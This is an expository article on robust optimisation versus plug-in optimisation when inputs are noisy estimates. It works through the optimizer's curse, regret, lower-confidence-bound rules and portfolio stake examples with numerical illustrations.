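# Robust optimisation and plug-in optimisation when the inputs are noisy estimates

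## Noisy estimates and two ways of choosing

Robust optimisation is a family of methods for making decisions when the numbers that determine the outcome are uncertain. The decision-maker specifies a range of plausible values for those numbers and picks the option whose worst result within the range is best. Abraham Wald, a founder of statistical decision theory, introduced this worst-case criterion in 1945. Delage's *A short introduction to robust optimization* traces the modern revival to 1998, when Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski took up a 1973 proposal by Allen Soyster that had long seemed too conservative to use.

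Plug-in optimisation, the more common practice, means estimating the uncertain numbers and then optimising as if the estimates were true. Researchers have found cases where robust optimisation, the more cautious method, earns more on average, even though plug-in optimisation maximises the estimated payoff and gives up none of it for caution.

### One choice, one estimate

A decision-maker has to pick an option $x$ from a menu. The payoff $f(x,\theta)$ depends on the option and on an input $\theta$ that she cannot observe. She computes an estimate $\hat\theta$ from data and then chooses once.

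That last condition matters because someone who chooses every day, unlike someone who chooses once, can try an uncertain option to learn about it and use the result later. Caution may then be the wrong policy. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that planning for the best case leads to the upper-confidence-bound algorithms common in repeated problems of this kind.

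The plug-in rule puts the estimate where the truth should go:

$$\text{choose } x \text{ to maximise } f(x,\hat\theta).$$

Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, calls this "as-if optimization", because the decision-maker acts as if the estimate were accurate. The robust rule replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set $U$, the collection of input values that she treats as plausible:

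$$\text{choose } x \text{ to maximise } \min_{\theta\in U} f(x,\theta).$$

Usually $U$ is a region centred on the estimate, such as a sphere, a box or an ellipsoid, and its size is called the radius. When the radius is zero, $U$ contains only the estimate, and the robust rule becomes the plug-in rule.

Suppose a commuter new to a town must buy a yearly pass for either the bus or the train. The payoff is the average number of minutes a day that the pass saves her over the year, compared with driving. She has timed the bus on 4 mornings and the train on 25. Times on both vary from morning to morning with a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

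| | Bus | Train |
|---|---|---|
| Mornings timed | 4 | 25 |
| Estimated saving (minutes) | 14 | 12 |
| Standard error | 5 | 2 |
| Estimate minus one standard error | 9 | 10 |
| True saving (unknown to her) | 9 | 11 |

Her estimates are unbiased. If a thousand commuters each timed four bus mornings, their averages would scatter around the true saving without tending to be too high or too low. The standard error measures how widely they would scatter. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of mornings, so it is 10/√4 = 5 for the bus and 10/√25 = 2 for the train. The random gap between an estimate and the true value is called estimation noise.

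Under the plug-in rule she buys the bus pass, since 14 is more than 12. If the uncertainty set contains every pair of savings within one standard error of the estimates, the bus could save as little as 9 minutes and the train as little as 10, so under the robust rule she buys the train pass. The robust choice depends on the radius of the set. At half a standard error, the worst cases are 11.5 minutes for the bus and 11 for the train, so she buys the bus pass. She switches to the train pass when the radius is above two thirds of a standard error.

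Out-of-sample payoff is what a decision yields in reality, rather than on the data used to choose it. The bus pass yields 9 minutes a day and the train 11. Regret is the shortfall from the best decision under the true inputs, which is 11 − 9 = 2 minutes for the bus and zero for the train. She doesn't know the payoff or the regret when she buys.

Governments face the same problem, with more at stake, when they divide a budget among social programmes. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses estimates of the benefit per dollar of net public spending, with standard errors, from randomised trials of 14 American social programmes. It treats programmes for people aged 25 and under separately from those for older people. The plug-in rule gives each age group's whole budget to the programme with the highest estimate, although in both groups a mixture of programmes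 has a more precisely estimated return. The paper's alternative rule subtracts $k$ standard errors from each estimated return before choosing, which is the commuter's worst-case calculation with $k$ as the radius.

Sometimes the unknown input is a whole probability distribution. A baker fixing a standing order for loaves needs more than average demand, because an unsold loaf and a disappointed customer cost different amounts. If she has recorded demand $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ on $n$ days, she can treat those days as the complete list of what may happen and maximise the average payoff over them:

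$$\text{choose } x \text{ to maximise } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x,Y_i).$$

Sample average approximation (SAA) is the plug-in rule with the observed distribution as the estimate. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the corresponding robust rule, whose uncertainty set consists of distributions close to the observed one.

### An inflated forecast and a worse choice

Writers on this subject often run together two complaints about the plug-in rule. One is that it overstates what the chosen option will earn. The other is that it leads to a worse option. Write $\hat x$ for the option chosen under the plug-in rule, and the difference is plain:

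$$\text{overstatement} = f(\hat x,\hat\theta) - f(\hat x,\theta), \qquad \text{regret} = \max_x f(x,\theta) - f(\hat x,\theta).$$

The commuter expected to save 14 minutes and saved 9, so her forecast was 5 minutes too high. Her regret was 2 minutes. Neither number determines the other. If the bus had saved 12 minutes and the train 11, her forecast would have been 2 minutes too high, but she would have bought the right pass. If the bus had saved 14 minutes and the train 15, she would have bought the wrong pass even though her forecast for the bus was correct.

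Even when the estimates are unbiased, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value on average, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the gap "post-decision disappointment" and write that plug-in problems "over-promise and underdeliver", while robust problems do the reverse, provided the uncertainty set contains the truth.

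That is a good reason to distrust the forecast, but not by itself a reason to choose differently. If the commuter had timed both services on the same number of mornings, their standard errors would be equal, and the robust rule would lower both estimates by the same amount. The bus would stay ahead, so she would buy the same pass, though with a more sober forecast. The textbook chapter *Robust Portfolio Optimization* gives the general version for an investor who maximises expected return, cannot bet against any asset, and guards against a box of possible returns. This investor's robust problem is the plug-in problem with each estimated return reduced by the half-width of its interval, so the portfolio does not change if the half-widths are all equal.

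A robust rule raises the payoff only if its caution changes the ranking of the options, and improves it often enough to make up for the times it worsens it. Even strong proof that the plug-in rule overstates its results is therefore not proof that a robust rule gives a higher payoff. Someone concerned only about the forecast can still choose by the plug-in rule and lower the forecast afterwards.

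### Noise in the data and change in the world

Robust methods are also used to guard against distribution shift, which is easy to confuse with estimation noise. Distribution shift is a change in the world between the time the data are gathered and the time the decision takes effect. Suppose the bus company cuts its timetable in March. The commuter's measurements may have been accurate, but they describe a service that no longer exists. Timing the bus on a hundred more mornings under the old timetable would have removed most of the estimation noise, but it would not have shown how the buses run after the cut.

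Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish noise and shift, which DRO addresses, from contaminated data, such as a morning timed with a faulty watch. They assign contamination to robust statistics, an older field that tries to repair it. Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, add protection against randomness that would remain even if the true distribution were known. A commuter who knew both true averages, and so faced no estimation error, might still prefer the steadier service because it carries less risk.

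An uncertainty set meant to cover noise should have a radius that shrinks as data accumulate, because the noise shrinks too, but a radius meant to cover shift has to match the size of the expected change, however much old data there is. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that most existing guarantees for DRO require a radius that shrinks to zero, so that DRO protects against overfitting (fitting the accidents of a particular sample) but not against sizeable shifts. The theory of policy choice usually leaves shift out. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, lists among the standard assumptions that the data come from the same distribution in which the policy will operate.

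The discussion below covers only noise, which makes some evidence hard to interpret. If a robust rule does better on next year's data, it may have corrected for noise or happened to guard against something that changed, and we can't tell which from the result alone.

### What it means to do better

A claim that one rule outperforms another needs a standard, and at least four are in use:

- average payoff, across the many samples that the decision-maker might have drawn;
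- spread, or how much the payoff varies around that average;
- bad-case payoff, such as the lowest payoff over the uncertainty set;
- worst-case regret, the largest average shortfall from the best decision under any true inputs considered possible.

All four can be used to evaluate a rule as a procedure, over repeated samples, without guaranteeing that any single decision is good. Opocher stresses that regret guarantees apply to the method used to produce a recommendation, and that a particular sample may still produce a poor one.

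The robust rule has a built-in advantage on bad-case payoff. Delage gives the example of a drug company that buys raw material containing an active agent. The plug-in plan promises a profit of 8,820 dollars, but if the material yields 2% less agent than estimated, profit falls to 6,889 dollars, 22% less than promised. The robust plan uses a different raw material with a better-known yield and guarantees 8,295 dollars, 6% below the plug-in plan's promise. The robust plan therefore offers much more security for a small reduction in promised profit, but these figures compare the plug-in plan's bad case with the robust plan's guarantee. Comparing the plans' average profits requires a separate calculation.

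They also favour the robust plan in this case, if the true yield is as likely to be 2% above the estimate as 2% below. The company gains nothing from a richer material because it has already spent its budget, so the plug-in plan averages about 7,850 dollars. Many problems, including the commuter's, lack this asymmetry, in which an error in one direction loses a lot of money and an error in the other gains none.

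*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse minimising worst-case regret with maximising worst-case payoff, two criteria that agree only in special cases. The commuter's ranges were 9 to 19 minutes for the bus and 10 to 14 for the train, so the train has the better worst payoff. But a train pass could leave her 9 minutes short of the best choice (10 against 19), and a bus pass at most 5 (9 against 14). If she minimises her largest possible regret, she buys the bus pass, as she would under the plug-in rule. Manski holds that there is "no clearly best way" to choose among options when none is at least as good as another in every possible state.

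In *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) find that the main benefit of DRO is a smaller spread in the out-of-sample payoff. For smooth problems, a little robustness substantially reduces the payoff's variance, while its effect on the average is almost an order of magnitude smaller. They call it "surprising" that the average sometimes rises.

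It is surprising when a robust rule wins on average payoff, because no robust rule aims at the average. The plug-in decision has, by definition, the highest estimated payoff on the data used to choose, so any advantage of a robust decision has to appear out of sample. Robust rules are meant to do better in bad cases, which doesn't matter to a person who cares only about averages. That person has a reason to switch if a robust rule wins on average payoff, since the plug-in rule has then failed at what it was meant to maximise.

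The better rule for the commuter depends on the true savings. The following figures assume that she repeats the whole exercise many times, with the same standard errors and normally distributed errors. If the true savings are 9 minutes for the bus and 11 for the train, the plug-in rule leads her to the wrong pass about 35% of the time and the robust rule about 18%. Average regret is 0.71 minutes for the plug-in rule and 0.35 for the robust rule. If the true savings are swapped, so that the bus is better, the plug-in rule's average regret stays at 0.71 minutes, but the robust rule's rises to 1.15 because it still penalises the bus for its large standard error. If both situations are equally likely, the plug-in rule has slightly lower average regret, at 0.71 minutes against 0.75.

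Which rule earns more therefore depends on facts that the estimates and standard errors do not contain, such as whether poorly measured options tend to be worse than they look. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*, similarly say that DRO sometimes beats SAA on average payoff but is not guaranteed to. Yang and Yuan (2026), in *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation*, judge SAA by worst-case regret. They find that, in the problems they study, its performance depends on the shape of the set of available decisions near the best one and on how often extreme observations occur.

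A proof applies to every problem that meets its assumptions, but it does not show whether a given real problem meets them. In a simulation, researchers set the true inputs themselves, so they can measure regret exactly. With historical or field data, they can test the rules under real conditions, but the true inputs are hidden, and noise and shift are mixed together.

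## Why choosing the highest estimate favours errors

An option can have the highest estimate because it is good, because its estimate is too high, or, often, for both reasons. Always choosing the highest estimate therefore tends to select options whose estimates are too high, which causes the optimizer's curse.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the curse in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved it for any list of unbiased estimates. They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the value of each of a client's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, traces the observation to Brown and Smidt, who noted in the 1970s that the estimates for a firm's adopted projects will look too optimistic because the firm turns down projects with low estimates. Harrison and March wrote about the resulting "postdecision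 surprise" in 1984, and Smith and Winkler took the term from them.

### The proof

Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ for its estimate. Let $c$ be the option with the highest estimate, which the decision-maker chooses, and let $b$ be the option that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the proof as a single chain:

$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

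The left side is the overstatement, and the right side is the error in the estimate of $b$. The first inequality holds because no option is truly better than $b$, so $v_b$ is at least as large as $v_c$. The second holds because no estimate is higher than that of $c$. Option $b$ is the best whatever the data, so the error in its estimate averages zero over repeated samples. The overstatement is never smaller than this error, so its average cannot be negative, and that average is positive unless $b$ always gets the highest estimate.

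The same argument works for a continuous range of options, such as the baker's possible orders. It requires only an unbiased estimate of the payoff for each order fixed in advance, and the average payoff over her recorded days is unbiased. SAA is therefore also subject to the curse.

The first inequality drops the quantity $v_b - v_c$, which is the regret. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, who study firms that test several treatments in an experiment and adopt the winner, keep it and obtain an identity:

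$$\underbrace{\hat v_c - v_c}_{\text{overstatement}} \;=\; \underbrace{v_b - v_c}_{\text{regret}} \;+\; (\hat v_c - v_b).$$

By the second inequality, the bracket averages zero or more. Average regret can therefore never exceed average overstatement, but it can be much smaller.

In Smith and Winkler's first example, three options are all truly worth 0, so no choice causes regret. Each estimate carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate is equally likely to fall above or below zero, so all three fall below zero one time in eight, and the highest is positive seven times in eight. The highest estimate is below $z$ only when all three are, which has probability $\Phi(z)^3$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that one estimate is below $z$. The mean of that distribution is $3/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or about 0.85. A decision-maker who chooses the option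 with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average but always gets 0.

### How large the overstatement is

The figure of 0.85 is in standard errors. If three bus routes were equally good and the commuter's estimate for each had a standard error of 5 minutes, she would overestimate the saving on her chosen route by a little over 4 minutes on average.

Having more options gives more chances of a large favourable error. In Smith and Winkler's calculations, the average overstatement is 0.56 standard errors with two equally good options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It keeps rising as options are added, but more and more slowly, reaching only about 2.5 with a hundred.

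More data reduce the bias from choosing the highest estimate. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) study the selection of the best of several models by their average score on a shared set of test cases. For equally good models and normal noise, they prove that the winner's total score is biased upwards by an amount proportional to the square root of the number of cases. The bias in the winner's average score is therefore inversely proportional to that square root, so four times as many cases halve it.

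Differences between the options' true values also reduce the overstatement. The overstatement is the error in the chosen option's estimate, so it cannot exceed the largest error among all the options. It reaches that limit when all the options are equally good, because the one with the largest error always wins. An option that is clearly better than the rest can win without a favourable error.

Smith and Winkler measured this effect with three options whose true values are evenly spaced, again with noise of standard deviation 1. The original paper's figures for the overstatement were wrong, so the table uses the corrected figures from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The regret in the last column follows from the probabilities of choosing the middle and the worst option.

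| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overstatement | Chance of choosing the best | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | all equal | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

For a gap of 1, the correction raises the overstatement from 0.22 in the 2006 paper to 0.54. Ben-Haim's notes from 2019 still reproduce the old figures. Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to their simulation model but give no details. The old figures agree, to within about 0.01, with the average of $\hat v_c - v_b$, the bracket in Berman and colleagues' identity. This is the difference between the winning estimate and the value of the best option, rather than the chosen one, so the old figures leave out the regret.

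In the table, overstatement is greatest when the options' true values are equal, which Smith and Winkler call "in a sense, the worst possible case". Equal values cause no regret, however, because every choice is equally good. Regret is greatest at a gap of about 0.8, where the options differ enough for a mistake to matter and the noise still leads to the wrong choice fairly often.

All these figures assume independent errors, but errors can also be shared. An oil company comparing several ways of developing one field may base every estimate on the same figure for the amount of oil in the ground. If that figure is too high, all the plans look too good, perhaps by a large amount, but the shared error cannot push one plan past another. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, each as likely to be overestimated as underestimated by a fixed amount, say 10. With independent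 errors, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option's estimate is 5 too high on average. With identical errors, the chosen option's estimate is 10 too high half the time and 10 too low the other half, so the average overstatement is zero.

### Equal noise and the best available choice

Gelman, who published a similar analysis with Rogard and Lu in 2007, insists in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse does not consist in making bad decisions. This is correct when the options are equally noisy and also exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data the decision-maker had no reason to expect any one to be better than another.

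To see why, suppose the commuter has timed the bus and the train equally often and estimates savings of 14 and 12 minutes. Let the true savings be $a$ and $b$, with $a$ the larger, and suppose she does not know which belongs to which service. Both arrangements were equally plausible before she collected any data. With normal noise and equal standard errors, the data are more probable under the arrangement that leaves the smaller sum of squared errors. If the bus has the larger saving, the sum is $(14-a)^2+(12-b)^2$. If the train has it, the sum is $(14-b)^2+(12-a)^2$, which is greater by

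$$2\,(14-12)\,(a-b).$$

This is positive for any $a$ greater than $b$, so the bus is more likely to be the better service. More noise weakens the evidence, but the evidence still favours the bus. The same argument applies to every pair on a longer list, so the option with the highest estimate is always the best choice given the estimates, even if its estimate is far too high.

Based on simulations with two equally noisy treatments, Berman and colleagues recommend using the uncorrected estimates to choose between them, whether the true difference is small or large. To predict how well the chosen treatment will do, they recommend correcting its estimate unless the difference is large. One such correction is cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to choose the winner and to estimate its value. This is useful for the prediction, but choosing on only part of the data would throw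 away information about which treatment is better.

### Unequal noise and the wrong choice

Suppose a decision-maker has eleven options and knows that one is worth exactly 1. The other ten are worth nothing, but she doesn't know that. She has only an unbiased estimate of each, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1.

Under the plug-in rule, she takes the good option only if all ten noisy estimates come out below 1. Each does so with probability 0.841, so all ten do so with probability

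$$0.841^{10} \approx 0.18.$$

The other 82% of the time, she picks a worthless option. Her average payoff is 0.18 when she could have had 1 for certain, so her average regret is 0.82. The estimate for the option she picks averages about 1.59. This time, the estimation errors lead her to choose a worse option as well as to overestimate its payoff.

No estimate in this example is biased, and the estimate of the good option is exact. If she had measured the good option as noisily as the others, it would have had the highest estimate about 32% of the time, and her average payoff would have been 0.32 instead of 0.18. More precise information about the best option lowers her payoff because an exact estimate cannot benefit from a favourable error, while each of the ten rivals still has a 16% chance of an error large enough to push its estimate above 1.

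She also chooses wrongly more often when the list contains more worthless rivals. She errs 16% of the time with one, 50% with four, and more than 99% with thirty. Under the plug-in rule, someone can therefore lose money by considering more options if the additional ones are poor and she has measured them badly.

Whether she should mark down a noisy option depends, as with the commuter, on whether the poorly measured options tend to be worse. This example assumes they do. Rasmusen's model of a manager deciding whether to replace a company's current policy shows how much the assumption matters. The manager knows that the current policy earns 100. The profits of possible new policies vary around an average of 90 with a standard deviation of 15, and the staff's estimates of them have errors with the same standard deviation. Rasmusen calculates that the manager should switch only if the estimate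 for a new policy is at least 110. But if the average new policy earned 110, the manager should switch at any estimate above 90, accepting some policies that look worse than the current one.

Rasmusen adds that the reason for special caution would disappear if the manager's estimate of the current policy were equally uncertain. Both policies would then be open to the same kind of error.

### Choosing the size of a bet

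Many decisions are about how much to do rather than which option to pick, and there noise can do damage even if only one quantity is uncertain. Consider an investor who decides what fraction $x$ of her wealth to put into a risky asset. The asset's return exceeds the safe interest rate by $m$ a year on average, and the variance of its return is $v$. Her payoff is

$$f(x) = mx - \frac{v}{2}x^2.$$

The first term is her average gain, and the second is a penalty for risk, which grows with the square of the stake. *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* (Kan and Zhou, 2005) uses this payoff with an adjustable weight on risk, set here to 1. Suppose $m$ is 5% and the standard deviation of the yearly return is 20%, so $v = 0.04$. An investor who knew both numbers would choose $x = m/v = 1.25$, borrowing an amount equal to a quarter of her wealth. Her payoff would be $m^2/(2v)$, or 3.1%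 a year.

Now suppose that she knows $v$ but has to estimate $m$ from ten yearly returns. In practice, she could measure the variance closely from daily prices, but daily prices over the same ten years would barely improve her estimate of the average return. The standard error of her estimate $\hat m$ is $20\%/\sqrt{10}$, or 6.3%, which is more than the 5% she is trying to measure. Under the plug-in rule, she stakes $\hat x = \hat m/v$.

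Her stake is right on average, since $\hat m$ is unbiased. Her payoff is not. Rewriting the payoff around the best stake gives

$$f(x) = \frac{m^2}{2v} - \frac{v}{2}\left(x - \frac{m}{v}\right)^2,$$

and putting in $\hat x = \hat m/v$ gives

$$f(\hat x) = \frac{m^2}{2v} - \frac{(\hat m - m)^2}{2v}.$$

The last term is the regret. The average of $(\hat m - m)^2$ is the squared standard error, $s^2$, so the average regret is

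$$\frac{s^2}{2v}.$$

Here $s^2$ is 0.004, and the loss is 0.004/0.08, or 5% a year. The plug-in investor earns 3.1% − 5% = −1.9% on average, so they would have done better to stay out of the asset.

If her estimate is one standard error too high, she stakes 2.8 times her wealth, and if it is one standard error too low, she bets a third of her wealth against the asset. Her payoff is −1.9% in both cases. The two errors cancel out in the average stake, but both reduce the payoff. Limits on borrowing and on betting against the asset would help, as long as the best stake was within them, because cutting an extreme stake back to the limit moves it closer to the best one.

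Her own calculation does not reveal the problem. She expects a payoff of $\hat m^2/(2v)$, which averages 8.1%. If $\hat m$ is too high, large stakes look better than they are, and she chooses a large one. On average, her forecast is 5 percentage points above the best achievable payoff, and her actual payoff is 5 points below it.

The plug-in investor breaks even when the squared standard error equals the square of the true mean. Since $s^2$ is $v/T$ after $T$ years, she needs

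$$T = \frac{v}{m^2} = \frac{0.04}{0.0025} = 16 \text{ years}$$

of data before her average payoff reaches zero, the amount that she could earn without any data by not investing. If she also had to estimate the variance from the same ten yearly returns, she would do far worse. The formula that Kan and Zhou derive for that case gives an average payoff of −14.3%, because a variance estimate that is too low inflates the stake and magnifies any error in the mean.

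### Losses that add up

Replacing $s^2$ with $v/T$ in the formula for the average regret makes the variance cancel:

$$\frac{s^2}{2v} = \frac{1}{2T}.$$

The loss from estimating a mean therefore depends only on the number of observations, not on the asset's volatility or its expected return above the safe rate.

If the investor makes $N$ independent bets of this kind, the gains and the charges for risk add up across bets, so the losses from noise do too. The total loss is the sum of $s_i^2/(2v_i)$, which is $N/(2T)$ if she has $T$ observations of each bet. Kan and Zhou show that the total is the same for correlated assets if the investor knows the variances and correlations.

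Suppose she has fifty years of data, which reduces the loss from noise to 1 percentage point per bet. Under the plug-in rule, she would earn an average of 3.1% − 1% = 2.1% on the asset described above. If she adds ten assets whose true average return is no better than the safe rate, the available gain stays at 3.1%, since an informed investor would put nothing into them. But each of the ten looks slightly profitable or unprofitable by accident, so she bets on or against it. The loss from noise rises to 11 percentage points, and her average payoff falls to −7.9%.

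This is overfitting in an exact sense. She loses $1/(2T)$ for every additional mean she estimates, whether or not knowing it would help her, so a bet is worth adding under the plug-in rule only if its own $m^2/v$ exceeds $1/T$. The inflation of the forecast grows in a similar way. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) finds that, for trading strategies that use several signals to predict the returns of several assets, the average return on the data used for fitting exceeds the average return on new data by the number of signals times the number of assets, divided by the number of observations. Doubling both the signals and the assets therefore quadruples the inflation, and it takes four times as much data to bring it back down.

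## How worst-case optimisation corrects for noise

Under the plug-in rule, an estimated saving of 14 minutes counts as 14 minutes whether it is based on 4 mornings of data or 400. A robust rule reduces each estimated payoff before comparing decisions, and it makes a larger reduction where an error in the inputs could lower the payoff more.

### The worst case as a charge

The worst payoff over an uncertainty set always equals the estimated payoff minus a charge:

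$$\min_{\theta\in U} f(x,\theta) = f(x,\hat\theta) - c(x).$$

The charge $c(x)$ is the most that the payoff of $x$ could fall if the inputs moved from the estimate to some other point in the set. It is never negative, because the set contains the estimate, and it is zero when the radius is zero. The robust rule therefore weighs a decision's estimated payoff against its sensitivity to error. (An optimiser that assumed the best inputs in the set would add a bonus for sensitivity instead.)

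Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define this sensitivity for DRO as the rate at which the worst-case average payoff falls as the set starts to grow from a radius of zero. They prove that, under mild conditions, this rate measures the spread of the payoff: it is zero only if the payoff never varies, doubles if every payoff doubles, and stays the same if every payoff rises by the same amount.

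The shape of the uncertainty set determines how the penalty subtracted from the estimated return depends on the holdings. Consider an investor who splits her money among several assets with uncertain average returns. If the set is a box, every return can be at its lower limit at once, so the penalty is the sum of each holding times its margin of error. An ellipsoid fitted to the standard errors and correlations of the estimates excludes that case. *Robust Portfolio Optimization* shows that the penalty is then a multiple of the standard error of the portfolio's estimated return. For four equally uncertain, independent estimates, an even split has half the penalty of a single holding under the ellipsoid, but the same penalty under the box. If the set limits only the sum of the absolute errors, the worst case puts the whole error on the largest holding. The investor then does best by holding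 equal amounts of several assets with the highest estimated returns, which practitioners had long done as a rule of thumb.

For a menu of separate options, an interval around each estimate gives the lower-confidence-bound rule:

$$\text{choose the option with the highest } \hat v_i - k\,s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the standard error of the estimate and $k$ is the radius. With normal noise, an option's true value lies below this bound about 16% of the time for $k=1$ and 2.3% of the time for $k=2$.

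### Ten guesses and one certainty

In the earlier example, a decision-maker had one option she knew was worth 1 and ten worthless ones she had measured with a standard error of 1. Under the plug-in rule, she chose wrongly 82% of the time.

The lower-confidence-bound rule takes nothing off the certain option, whose standard error is zero. A noisy option now wins only if its estimate exceeds $1+k$, so she makes the right choice with probability $\Phi(1+k)^{10}$:

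$$k=1:\; 0.9772^{10}\approx 0.79, \qquad k=2:\; 0.99865^{10}\approx 0.987.$$

With a margin of one standard error, wrong picks fall from 82% to 21%, and with two they fall to about 1%. Her average payoff rises from 0.18 to 0.79 and 0.99, respectively. The rule doesn't change the order of the ten noisy options, so the whole gain comes from comparing them with the certain one.

Caution costs nothing in this example because no noisy option is worth having. Suppose instead that one of the ten is truly worth 3 and the other nine are still worthless. It wins if its estimate $g$ exceeds both $1+k$ and the nine other estimates, which has probability

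$$\int_{1+k}^{\infty}\phi(g-3)\,\Phi(g)^9\,dg,$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. She takes the certain option if all ten estimates fall below $1+k$, which has probability $\Phi(k-2)\,\Phi(1+k)^9$. Her average payoff is three times the first probability plus the second.

| Standard errors subtracted | Picks the option worth 3 | Picks the certain option | Average payoff | Average payoff if all ten are worthless |
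|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plug-in) | 90% | 0.5% | 2.71 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 82% | 13% | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 50% | 49% | 1.99 | 0.99 |

Subtracting two standard errors now lowers her average result by 0.7, because she passes over the best option half the time. Subtracting one lowers it by only 0.12, and raises it by 0.62 if all ten options are worthless. If she considers the two situations equally likely, one standard error is the best of the three radii. The plug-in rule does better only if she is at least 84% sure that a valuable option is on the list.

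### A smaller stake, or none

The investor with a single risky asset chooses her stake $x$ from a known variance $v$ and an estimate $\hat m$ of the mean, with standard error $s$. Let her uncertainty set be the interval from $\hat m - s$ to $\hat m + s$. If she bets on the asset, the worst case is the lower end, and if she bets against it, the worst case is the upper end. Her robust problem is therefore

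$$\text{choose } x \text{ to maximise } \hat m x - s|x| - \frac{v}{2}x^2.$$

The worst-case penalty is proportional to the stake. A very small stake earns her at most $|\hat m|$ per unit, and the penalty subtracts one standard error, $s$, per unit, so she stakes nothing unless the estimate is more than one standard error from zero. If it is, she moves the estimate one standard error towards zero and stakes the result divided by $v$.

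The true mean is 5%, and with ten years of data the standard error $s$ is 6.3%. If the estimate is one standard error too high, the robust investor stakes the optimal 1.25 times her wealth, while the plug-in investor stakes 2.8 times. If it is one standard error too low, she stays out, while the plug-in investor bets against an asset whose true mean is positive. But she also stays out if the estimate is exactly right, because 5% is less than one standard error, and so forgoes a payoff of 3.1%. Overall, she stays out about 55% of the time.

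To find her average payoff, let $t = m/s$ be the true mean in standard errors, and let $r$ be the average squared distance between the estimate she acts on and the truth, in units of $s^2$. The plug-in investor has $r=1$. For the robust investor, averaging over normal noise gives

$$r(t) = 2 + (t^2-2)\left[\Phi(1-t)-\Phi(-1-t)\right] - (1-t)\,\phi(1+t) - (1+t)\,\phi(1-t).$$

The best achievable payoff is $m^2/(2v) = t^2/(2T)$ with $T$ years of data, and the average regret is $r/(2T)$, so the average payoff is

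$$\frac{t^2 - r}{2T}.$$

For ten years, $t = 0.79$ and $r = 0.53$, which gives $(0.625-0.533)/20$, or about 0.5% a year.

| Years of data | $t$ | $r$, robust | Robust payoff | Plug-in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.53 | +0.5% | −1.9% |
| 26 | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 1.77 | 1.43 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 160 | 3.16 | 1.96 | 2.5% | 2.8% |

The two rules earn the same when $r=1$, which happens at a true mean of about 1.3 standard errors. Below that mean, the robust investor gains more from avoiding stakes that are far too large than she loses by staking too little. Above it, she still cuts her stake even though it was already about right, and her $r$ approaches 2, with one unit of loss from the noise and another from the cut. She breaks even after a little less than 7 years of data, compared with 16 for the plug-in investor.

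The difference is larger if the investor also has to consider assets that are not worth buying. An asset with a true mean of zero has $t=0$ and $r=0.15$, so it reduces the robust investor's payoff by only 15% as much as the plug-in investor's. With fifty years of data, adding ten such assets reduces the plug-in investor's payoff from 2.1% to −7.9%. It reduces the robust investor's payoff from 1.7% to 0.2% if she uses a separate interval for each asset.

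### Reweighting the observed days

The baker's uncertainty set has to contain whole distributions, and one way to build it is to change the weights on the observed days. SAA gives each of the $n$ days a weight of $1/n$. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, allow any non-negative weights $p_i$ that sum to one and satisfy

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n (np_i-1)^2 \le \rho.$$

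The left side is $n$ times the chi-square divergence, a measure of how far the weights are from equal. Let $z_i$ be a decision's payoff on day $i$, with average $\bar z$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ over the $n$ days. Write $p_i = 1/n + u_i$. The changes $u_i$ sum to zero, so the reweighted average is

$$\sum_i p_i z_i = \bar z + \sum_i u_i (z_i-\bar z).$$

The constraint on the weights means that the squares of the $u_i$ sum to at most $2\rho/n^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum then cannot fall below $-\sqrt{2\rho}\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$. It reaches that value if each day loses weight in proportion to how far its payoff lies above the average. The worst case is therefore

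$$\bar z - \sqrt{2\rho}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

Since $\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$ is the standard error of the average payoff, this is a lower confidence bound with $k=\sqrt{2\rho}$.

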